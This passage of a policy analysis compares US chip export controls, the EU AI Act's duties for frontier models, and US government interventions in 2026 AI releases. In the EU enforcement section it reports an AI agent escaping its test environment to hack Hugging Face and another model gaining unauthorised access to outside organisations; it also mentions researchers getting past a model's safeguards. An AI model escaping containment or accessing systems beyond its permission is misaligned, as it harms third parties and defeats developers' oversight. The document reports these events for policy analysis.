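Utilisation often falls at 8 bits, so the second row is optimistic. Both rows leave out failed runs and preliminary experiments. Even so, a patient customer could pass the EU's threshold within about a year without crossing the American one. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> this way is unrealistic because the model would be obsolete long before it was finished.

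DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. On 760 chips this would take about five months. DeepSeek-V3 was among the best open-weight models when it came out in December 2024. The threshold therefore allows a developer to train a model roughly as good as the best open models of two years ago, or somewhat better if the developer has learned to train more efficiently since then. A customer could also use the computing power to improve an existing open model.

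BIS also wants to limit the running of advanced models, but its threshold is looser for this than for training. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) needs about 200 billion operations to produce one. Running a model usually uses chips less efficiently than training does. If the data centre ran at 10 percent of top speed, it could still produce about 375,000 tokens a second, enough to serve 7,500 people at once at 50 tokens a second each. If the model were good at finding security flaws, that capacity would be enough for a large hacking operation.

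The threshold also applies to each data centre, or group of linked ones, rather than to each customer. It counts the total computing power provided to all companies in the restricted group. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as ones that share resources and work as a unified whole. On this reading, a Chinese company could rent 10,000,000 TPP from each of five unconnected operators without any of them needing a licence, provided they had no other customers in the restricted group. The company could not easily use all five for one training run, since connecting them would probably make them count as linked, but it could use them for separate experiments or to run finished models.

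None of these figures limits China's total computing power. Under the January conditions, a manufacturer with 200,000 American sales could seek licences for up to 100,000 H200s. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, so these chips would total 1.6 billion TPP, more than 130 times the remote-access threshold of 12,000,000, which determines when someone has to ask for permission. How much computing power Chinese developers get depends on how BIS responds to requests and how many chips they obtain without asking.

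### Chip deals with the Gulf states

The Gulf states were already subject to licence requirements, and they have negotiated directly with the US government. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced plans for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to align its national security regulations with American ones and to guard against the diversion of American technology. It also agreed to fund data centres in the United States at least as large as those it was getting at home, a commitment that concerns investment more than risk.

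The Commerce Department gave local companies their first large approvals that November. It authorised G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. A GB300 is several times as powerful as an H100, but even at the H100's rating, 35,000 chips would come to 553 million TPP. That is 46 times the remote-access threshold and about 70 percent of the quota that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given a country for three years. In July 2026 BIS announced that it was further easing export controls for the UAE.

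The UAE and Saudi Arabia had no part in making US export law, but they had the money and diplomatic weight to bargain for terms of their own, so they are not excluded in quite the way Malaysia was in November 2026. Most countries have less to offer. Replacing a general quota with individual deals probably widened the gap in access between rich and poor states, although a company in Kenya, which would have faced a quota under the old rule, is now better off.

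| Buyer of advanced AI chips | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Rules since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan company in Kenya | National quota; small orders exempt | No licence required because of the country |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | National quota; small orders exempt | Licence required |
| American company in Malaysia | Approved status with a 25 percent limit, or the national quota | No licence if the seller reports the shipment |
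| UAE company in the UAE | National quota, which an arrangement could double | Licence required; terms partly negotiated |

The last column covers only the country requirements. Any of these buyers would also need a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP.

### Diversion, security and model safety

Most of the conditions in these rules concern who ends up with the chips or the computing power. Sellers must check their customers' ownership, data centres must check who rents from them, and American companies' suppliers must report what they ship. Fewer conditions concern security. The AI Diffusion Rule set detailed security standards for approved operators' networks and staff, and the Gulf approvals also include security conditions. BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule mentions due diligence but no general security standard for data centres. That rule also abolished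 the control on model weights, so a developer no longer needs a licence under that control to store its best closed model on a server abroad.

BIS's summary contains no requirement to make a model safe. A Malaysian company that obtains a licence does not have to test whether its model will help someone build a weapon, install safeguards against misuse, or report an accident. The AI Diffusion Rule had no such requirement either, although it controlled model weights based on training compute. Both rules therefore leave the risk level to the approved buyer and to local law.

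In the preamble to its November rule, BIS says that a hostile state might use advanced AI for weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. The controls may give people in Malaysia or Kenya some protection against such a state, but not against accidents, criminals who use an approved company's model, or a company in a friendly country that trains a model it cannot control.

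There is a reasonable safety case for having chip controls, but a weaker one for where BIS has drawn the lines. Limiting access is arguably the best safety measure available, because nobody yet has reliable tests for the most serious dangers and chips are easier to count. But an exemption for American-owned data centres, or a Chinese quota tied to American sales, has no clear connection with how likely a model is to cause harm.

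BIS could add safety conditions without writing a new rule. It reviews remote-access applications case by case, so it could approve a data centre on condition that its customers test their models before releasing them. But licence decisions are generally confidential under US law, so people living near the data centre would have no way of knowing about such a condition unless BIS or the licence holder published it.

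## What the EU requires of AI models sold in its market

A developer that wants to sell one of the most capable models in Europe has to test it, reduce the risks it finds and report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act for general-purpose models. Neither the Act nor its code of practice sets a maximum acceptable level of risk. Each developer proposes its own limit, which the AI Office can challenge. BIS's published rules, by contrast, do not address whether the models that a chip buyer trains are safe.

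### Developers outside the EU

The EU AI Act binds foreign developers even if they give their models away in Europe. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act also covers models that companies build into AI systems or use internally for work essential to a service they sell.

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative within it, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes. The representative keeps the technical documents and deals with the AI Office, so the Commission has someone within its jurisdiction to contact.

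All providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. They must also write technical documentation unless the model is free and open-source. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models.

The Act defines systemic risk by its effect on Europe. Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the definition, which requires that the risk come from a model's high-impact capabilities and have "a significant impact on the Union market". Read literally, this excludes a danger that would affect only Kenya. Many dangers are similar everywhere, so testing whether a model can help with biological weapons protects Kenyans too. But a developer could satisfy the Act without testing whether its model can manipulate voters in Swahili.

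### The threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations

*Article 51* of the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in total. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top 16-bit speed would need about 7 million hours to perform that many. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, this would cost roughly $14 million, which many companies can afford.

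The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter said they had written it for about 5 to 15 providers, but that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. In their statement, published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better measure.

The threshold can also miss capable models. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

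Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes this necessary. In May 2026 the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as under review, but it had not changed by late July. The European Parliament and the EU's national governments can object to an amendment, but governments outside the EU cannot, even though the threshold determines which of their companies take on the extra duties.

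### Duties and penalties

A provider of a model with systemic risk has four additional duties:

- It must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.
- It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

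The AI Office can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports that the Commission adopted detailed procedures for these evaluations on 20 July 2026, including access to the model through the interfaces that software developers use.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may then request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. To request risk reduction, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" from its evaluation. It can request withdrawal without such a concern, as long as the request is necessary and appropriate. The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first, and can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding.

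Fines give companies a strong reason to comply with these requests. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 101* gives the maximum as 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million, because 3 percent of that is only €3 million.

A withdrawal under Article 93 applies only to the EU market. The Commission could order a Korean developer to stop selling its model in Germany, but the developer would decide whether to keep selling it in Kenya.

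### How a developer sets its own limit

The Act gives little guidance on how to judge whether a risk is acceptable. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, is much more detailed. It is a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show they comply with the law. Its Safety and Security chapter, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk.

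A company that signs the chapter must write a Safety and Security Framework, a document that explains how it manages these risks. The chapter names four that every signatory has to consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of many people or of important decision-makers

For each of these risks, the company defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond the model's current abilities. The company then explains which tiers it considers acceptable, with which safeguards, and why. It also estimates when it will have a model that reaches the next tier.

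Suppose a company sets three tiers of cyberattack capability. A model in the lowest tier can find known flaws in software, one in the middle can break into a weakly defended network, and one in the top can break into a well-defended network. The company might sell a middle-tier model to anyone if a filter blocks requests for help with attacks. A more cautious company might sell the same model only to vetted customers. Both could follow the Code if they justify their choices.

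The company must also leave a safety margin, since its tests may have missed some of the model's abilities and users may get around its safeguards. The Code does not set the size of the margin. It requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate". The Code's example of a numerical estimate uses the placeholders X and Y for the percentages and the damage in euros.

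Some of the Code's numbers apply to every signatory, but none limits the expected harm. Each signatory's security plan must at least cover outside attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Such attackers are more like a criminal gang than a national intelligence service, which a company must plan for only if it expects one to attack.

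The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The most powerful open-weight model therefore sets the capability level below which the commitment requires no protection, as it does for the weight controls in the AI Diffusion Rule.

Another provision uses existing risk as a baseline by letting a company reduce some of its testing if a new model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". Models on the market before the Code appeared can qualify without going through the Code's assessment if the company knows enough about them and has no other reason to think their risks are unacceptable. A company's own older models are the obvious candidates, so the baseline may differ between developers.

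CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide how much risk to accept, but argues that setting the criteria in advance stops them from changing those criteria just before a release. The Code does make such late changes harder, but a company can revise its Framework between models if it records and explains the change, so its criteria can still shift over a few years.

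### From notification to release

Suppose the developer in Seoul signs the chapter and plans to train a model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. On 20,000 H100s, again at 40 percent of top speed, the run would take about six weeks and pass the threshold after two. The Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. The developer already knows this from its plan, so it can't wait until training ends.

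| Step | Deadline for the developer |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Two weeks after learning that training will pass 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Approve its Framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release |
| Give the AI Office the full Framework | Five business days after approval |
| Complete the full risk assessment | Before release |
| Give the AI Office a Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
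| Update the Model Report | At least every six months while the model is among its most capable, with some exceptions |

During training, the developer runs quick automated tests. Before release, it does the full assessment and normally brings in independent evaluators. Suppose the assessment shows that the model can break into a well-defended network, a capability the Framework allows only for vetted customers. The developer can restrict access, or add safeguards and assess the model again. If it still judges the risk unacceptable, it must not release the model.

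Otherwise, the Seoul developer sends the AI Office a Model Report with its test results, its reasons for considering the risk acceptable and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It can release the model without waiting for approval and defend the decision afterwards, whereas an American exporter that needs a chip licence cannot ship until BIS agrees.

If someone uses the model in a serious cyberattack, the developer has five days from learning of the model's involvement to send a first report. The deadline is two days if the model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days if it contributed to a death, and 15 days if it contributed to serious harm to health, property or the environment.

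An American developer following the same steps might have to send an incomplete report, because the Code allows companies to remove information when their own country's national security law requires it. American law would then limit what European officials can learn about a model sold in Europe.

### Who signed and who refused

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Microsoft and IBM also signed. In the summer of 2025, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, leaving out the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no major Chinese developer.

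A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider of a model with systemic risk must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means if it follows neither an approved code nor a European standard. Meta might rely on its own safety framework, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares with the Code and with other companies' frameworks. Even for companies that sign, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

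### Who wrote the Code

The Commission appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, who led the drafting for nine months and revised the text after comments from AI companies, civil society groups and other experts. Those responsible for the safety chapter included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Markus Anderljung, co-author of the 2022 forecast of the Act's influence abroad. An unsigned website, *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice*, puts the number of participants in the drafting at more than 1,000 and mentions "international observers" without identifying them.

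The Commission and the EU's member states then confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance. The member states act through the AI Board, where each has one representative. The Act, as published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, allows the Board to invite other authorities to meetings case by case, but does not give non-EU governments a seat or a vote.

Foreign governments have some indirect influence. The Act requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account, and signatories must consider relevant information from bodies that the AI Office endorses for this purpose, such as the international network of government AI safety institutes. Companies must also explain whether governments or other outsiders can influence their release decisions. But an American company that planned to sell in Europe had a clearer way to take part in the drafting than Malaysia's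 government did.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a 60-member scientific panel to support the office and new channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was also expanding the office. A year earlier, the safety chapter's chairs had called for 100 staff in the office's safety unit alone.

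The EU's simplification package, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), became law in July. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). This gives an Indian company selling hiring software, for example, more time to comply. The Commission's edition of the Act, which marks the passages that the package changed, shows no changes to the articles on the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold and on withdrawing models. Frontier developers therefore have to comply now, except that they have until August 2027 for models that were on the EU market before August 2025.

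The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that more than 30 providers received requests, some about security and others about copyright. The Commission did not name the recipients. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said that some providers had not received a request because they had already been in close dialogue with officials, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

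Two incidents that summer made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said these providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

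Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that article, the AI Office had sent them requests for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. As of early December 2026, the Commission has publicly used only the mildest of its powers and does not appear to have fined any model provider or ordered a model off the market.

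Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the two incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether an accidental escape counts as such testing. Whether the Act applies would also depend on whether the companies were already selling the same models in Europe.

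The Code goes further than the Act because its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also agreed to manage risks and report serious incidents during development. But the Code is voluntary, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the law. If the exclusion covers these tests, the AI Office may have no power over a dangerous model until its developer puts it on sale in Europe.

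## Conditions on cloud computing and access to AI models

When customers use chips or models remotely, the owner can check who they are, see how much they use and cut them off at any time. American companies chose some of the conditions on this access themselves, and the US government ordered, requested or proposed others. From abroad, it can be hard to tell which is which.

### A proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

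In January 2024 the Commerce Department (2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. It was acting on two presidential orders, one from January 2021 about foreign hackers who rent American servers and one from October 2023 about AI.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), a copy of the draft in a database of AI laws, would require cloud providers to find out whether a customer, and anyone who controls the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it, is a US person. If they all are, the provider would have nothing more to do. Otherwise it would have to collect names, addresses, payment details and the IP addresses the customer connects from, and keep them for at least two years after the account closes. Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have to run the same checks.

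Providers would also have to report some AI training by foreigners. Suppose a Kenyan developer rents American servers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Within 15 days of learning about it, the provider would have to tell the Commerce Department who the developer is, how many operations the training will take, when it will start and finish, and how the developer will protect the weights. The draft sets no compute threshold, because the department planned to define the relevant models later. The developer would not need permission, and nobody would have to test the model for safety. The reporting rules give Kenya's government no right to the information.

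Under the draft's most severe provision, the commerce secretary could prohibit or restrict accounts for customers in an entire country if a significant number of people there used American cloud services for cyberattacks. The secretary would consider, among other factors, whether the country has a legal cooperation treaty with the United States. The secretary would also have to consult other US agencies, give reasons in an unclassified document and notify Congress. Providers would not have to act for at least 180 days, and the measure would lapse after a year unless the secretary extended it. The country's government would have no right to a hearing, but it could probably read the reasons and would have about six months to negotiate.

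The proposal never became a binding rule, and AGORA still lists it as not enacted. On 20 January 2025, President Trump rescinded the October 2023 order that had called for the reporting requirement. A newer, less demanding bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), an article by the Indian news agency IANS.

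### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the legislation tracker The Lobby (*Remote Access Security Act*). The Senate then referred the bill to its Banking Committee, the latest step recorded by another tracker, PolicySoup (*Remote Access Security Act*).

The US House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to the activities that the Commerce Department can control under export law. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction through a network, from somewhere other than where the item is. The commerce secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy. The department would have to write regulations before anyone needed a licence for remote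 access.

BIS's 12,000,000 TPP rule for data centres that serve Chinese companies already addresses part of the problem. The bill would let BIS control the use of chips as well as their shipment. Chips in Virginia are under US jurisdiction, so the department could stop a Chinese company from using them remotely from Beijing, which the November 2026 rule does not do.

The definition could arguably cover finished models too. Export law treats software as an item, and a person in Nairobi who sends questions to a model in an American data centre is using software through a network. If the courts accepted this reading, the department could regulate foreigners' everyday use of a chatbot without relying on the uncertain idea that such use is a deemed export.

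The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about the security risk, how the regulations address it and how they might affect the American economy. It could do this in secret where necessary. The bill does not require the department to consider the effects on other countries' economies or to consult their governments.

### Companies' own restrictions

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a list of countries where they offer their services. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are on neither list. US sanctions explain some of the omissions. But US law did not generally prohibit selling chatbot access in China when the companies drew up their lists, so they left China out largely for business and security reasons.

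Anthropic already restricted access by location, and in September 2025 it added a restriction based on ownership. It barred companies that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China. A Singaporean firm that is 60 percent owned by a Chinese company would therefore lose access, even though Anthropic serves Singapore.

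Anthropic gave security reasons for barring Chinese-owned companies, including the possibility that the Chinese state could compel them to share data. But the restriction depends on who owns the customer, not on how carefully it would use Claude, so even a careful Chinese-owned clinic in Singapore is barred. BIS adopted a similar test for data centres 14 months later, based on where a customer or its parent has its headquarters.

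Usage policies are closer to safety rules. Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit ordinary customers in every country from using their models to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. To the extent that the companies can detect violations, these bans reduce risk in Kenya as well as in the United States. The policies are public, but a company can change them without any government's approval. A country that finds them too lax can pass its own law, although a developer might leave a small market rather than comply.

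The US government has other ways to put pressure on a developer. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the Department of Defense has been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February 2026. Anthropic had tried to negotiate the terms on which the department could use its models on classified systems. The administration designated the company a "supply chain risk" and has gone to court to defend that designation.

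### Who could use Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company did not release it to the public. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers exploited them. Anthropic itself decided to limit access, for safety reasons.

The first participants were a small group of American organisations, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Anthropic later planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Even if the expansion covered 20 countries, more than 170 of the United Nations' 193 members would have no organisation in it.

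Anthropic does not appear to have published rules for choosing between countries. The project's aim is a reason to start with organisations whose software many others use. Fixing a common operating system also protects people in countries with no participant, although it helps less for a Kenyan bank that wrote its own payment software.

Accounts conflict on when the EU gained access to Mythos. AI Frontiers wrote on 19 June that it had done so about two months after the first American organisations. But according to Axios, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 1 July that the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its discussions with Anthropic to gain access, and that it had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. The EU may have gained access in early June and lost it when the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend foreign access to Mythos 5, but neither account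 explains the difference. Either way, the EU waited at least two months. The Commission can order a model off the European market, but the AI Act gives it no power to make a developer offer one there.

Some Europeans did not want the model. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were too weak. AI Frontiers replied that companies and governments need frontier models to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. The two arguments partly concern different risks. When Anthropic keeps a powerful hacking model from the public, it makes attacks less likely everywhere, including in countries that had no say in the decision. But only organisations in the project can use the model to repair their own systems.

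By late June, Anthropic was no longer choosing the participants alone. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reports that the US government was controlling which companies could use Anthropic's new models. After the government lifted its export controls on 30 June, the company and the administration continued Project Glasswing together, and the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access.

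### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June 2026. At the US government's request, it gave them only to a small group of "trusted partners" and told the government who they were. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by a risk consultancy, the government had vetted these partners. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from a right-of-centre think tank, all of them appeared to be US companies.

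OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news", and the company said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had allowed OpenAI to launch broadly, as the Center for American Progress recounts. The public restriction had lasted about 12 days.

OpenAI limited the release at the government's request, without a legal order, but the request came two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models offline. The concern was security, but if all the partners were American, the limit also restricted foreigners by nationality. A Malaysian hospital that wanted early access to protect its network had no published criteria to meet and no official way to apply.

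### Government testing before release

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the order against Anthropic. It asks the Treasury and several security agencies to set up a system for examining powerful models before release. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the system has four parts:

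- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability.
- A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government work together to choose partners for early access.

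The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. If the government tests a model for 30 days and the partners then use it for another 20, a customer in Seoul would get it at least 50 days after the tests began. The executive order does not limit how long the partner stage can last.

The tests also cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to consider both risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

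The framework is voluntary because the executive order does not require developers to take part or penalise those that refuse. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or government approval before release. According to Just Security, a website on national security law, Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement in this order because the order relied on no statute that would allow one. The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary system might miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

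### Why critics call it licensing

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that the system is voluntary in name only. The June order against Anthropic showed that the government could take a model offline without a licensing law. OpenAI then accepted limits it did not want, and released GPT-5.6 widely only after the government agreed. A company that waits for approval because it fears punishment needs a licence in practice. Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but says that the steps together did.

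Critics with different politics have reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation post says its author predicted an involuntary approval system when Trump signed the executive order, and that events have proved the prediction right. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* gives Section 3(c) more weight as a barrier to licensing, but points out that the order also creates a government test of when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need.

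Conner's best evidence is that OpenAI publicly regretted the delay but accepted it anyway. It is reasonable to infer that the company acted out of fear, but it may also have thought the government's concern was legitimate, or wanted to keep the government as a customer.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August, after both the Anthropic order and the limits on GPT-5.6, so neither case shows the final framework in use, although Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes the government as using the voluntary system in both. The cases are better evidence of what Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* calls case-by-case intervention without clear rules. They show that the government can control a release, which gives developers a reason to cooperate with the framework, but not what happens to a developer that declines to take part now.

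Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, with public disclosure and a right to go to court. An ordinary licensing law would usually include some of these protections, so an informal system can leave developers worse off than a formal one.

### When the criteria are secret

The administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who was allowed to read it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

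A foreign government cannot tell how much risk American officials accepted when they raised no objection to a model's release. The NSA may have found that the model could break into a weakly defended hospital network and decided that American hospitals were ready. Malaysian hospitals might still be vulnerable. If the United States delays foreign access instead, Malaysia cannot tell whether to improve its security, change its policy towards China or wait.

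Several US senators have written to the administration for details of the framework, and Congress can hold hearings, whereas Malaysia can ask only through diplomats. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that strategic partners should be part of the process so that countries apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

| Condition | Who decides | Main test | What an affected government can do |
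|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed customer checks | Commerce Department | Foreign nationality; past cyberattacks for country-wide limits | Read the draft and comment; no right to a hearing |
| Remote Access Security Act (not law) | Congress, then Commerce Department | Foreign nationality and security risk | Read the bill; no formal role |
| Country lists and Anthropic's ownership rule | The company | Location or ownership | Read the terms and ask for a change |
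| Usage policies | The company | Harmful use | Read them; pass stricter laws at home |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic, with the US government since June 2026 | Defensive use; country criteria unpublished | Negotiate with both |
| GPT-5.6 preview (ended July 2026) | OpenAI, at the US government's request | Government vetting; criteria unpublished | Ask through diplomats |
| Testing framework | US agencies and participating developers | Hacking ability; threshold classified | Ask through diplomats; the order creates no enforceable rights |

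There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the agency most. But secrecy has commercial as well as political drawbacks. RANE argues that American limits could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. Buyers have another reason to switch if their supplier is unpredictable. The agencies could keep the tests classified and still publish who makes each decision, how long it takes and how a developer or foreign government can ask them to reconsider.

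## The 18-day withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defending software. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either version, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide. The department withdrew its order after 18 days.

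### From release to shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards soon after the release. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The White House asked the NSA to help review the problem. The agency replied that Fable 5's safeguards could be stripped away, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

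Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 pm Washington time the government gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down and did not explain the threat. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

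A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign staff. A Malaysian engineer in California on a work visa counted as a foreign national, but a permanent resident did not. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone, including Americans, and kept its older models available.

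| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Lutnick required a licence for all foreign nationals | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempted a list of organisations | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdrew the order | No customers until the next day | Approved US organisations |
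| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks on other partners |

The exemption of 26 June covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It also covered the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. A Malaysian engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but a power company in Malaysia could not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). He withdrew the order on 30 June, while Anthropic and the government were still discussing when Glasswing's international partners could have Mythos 5.

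### The legal instrument

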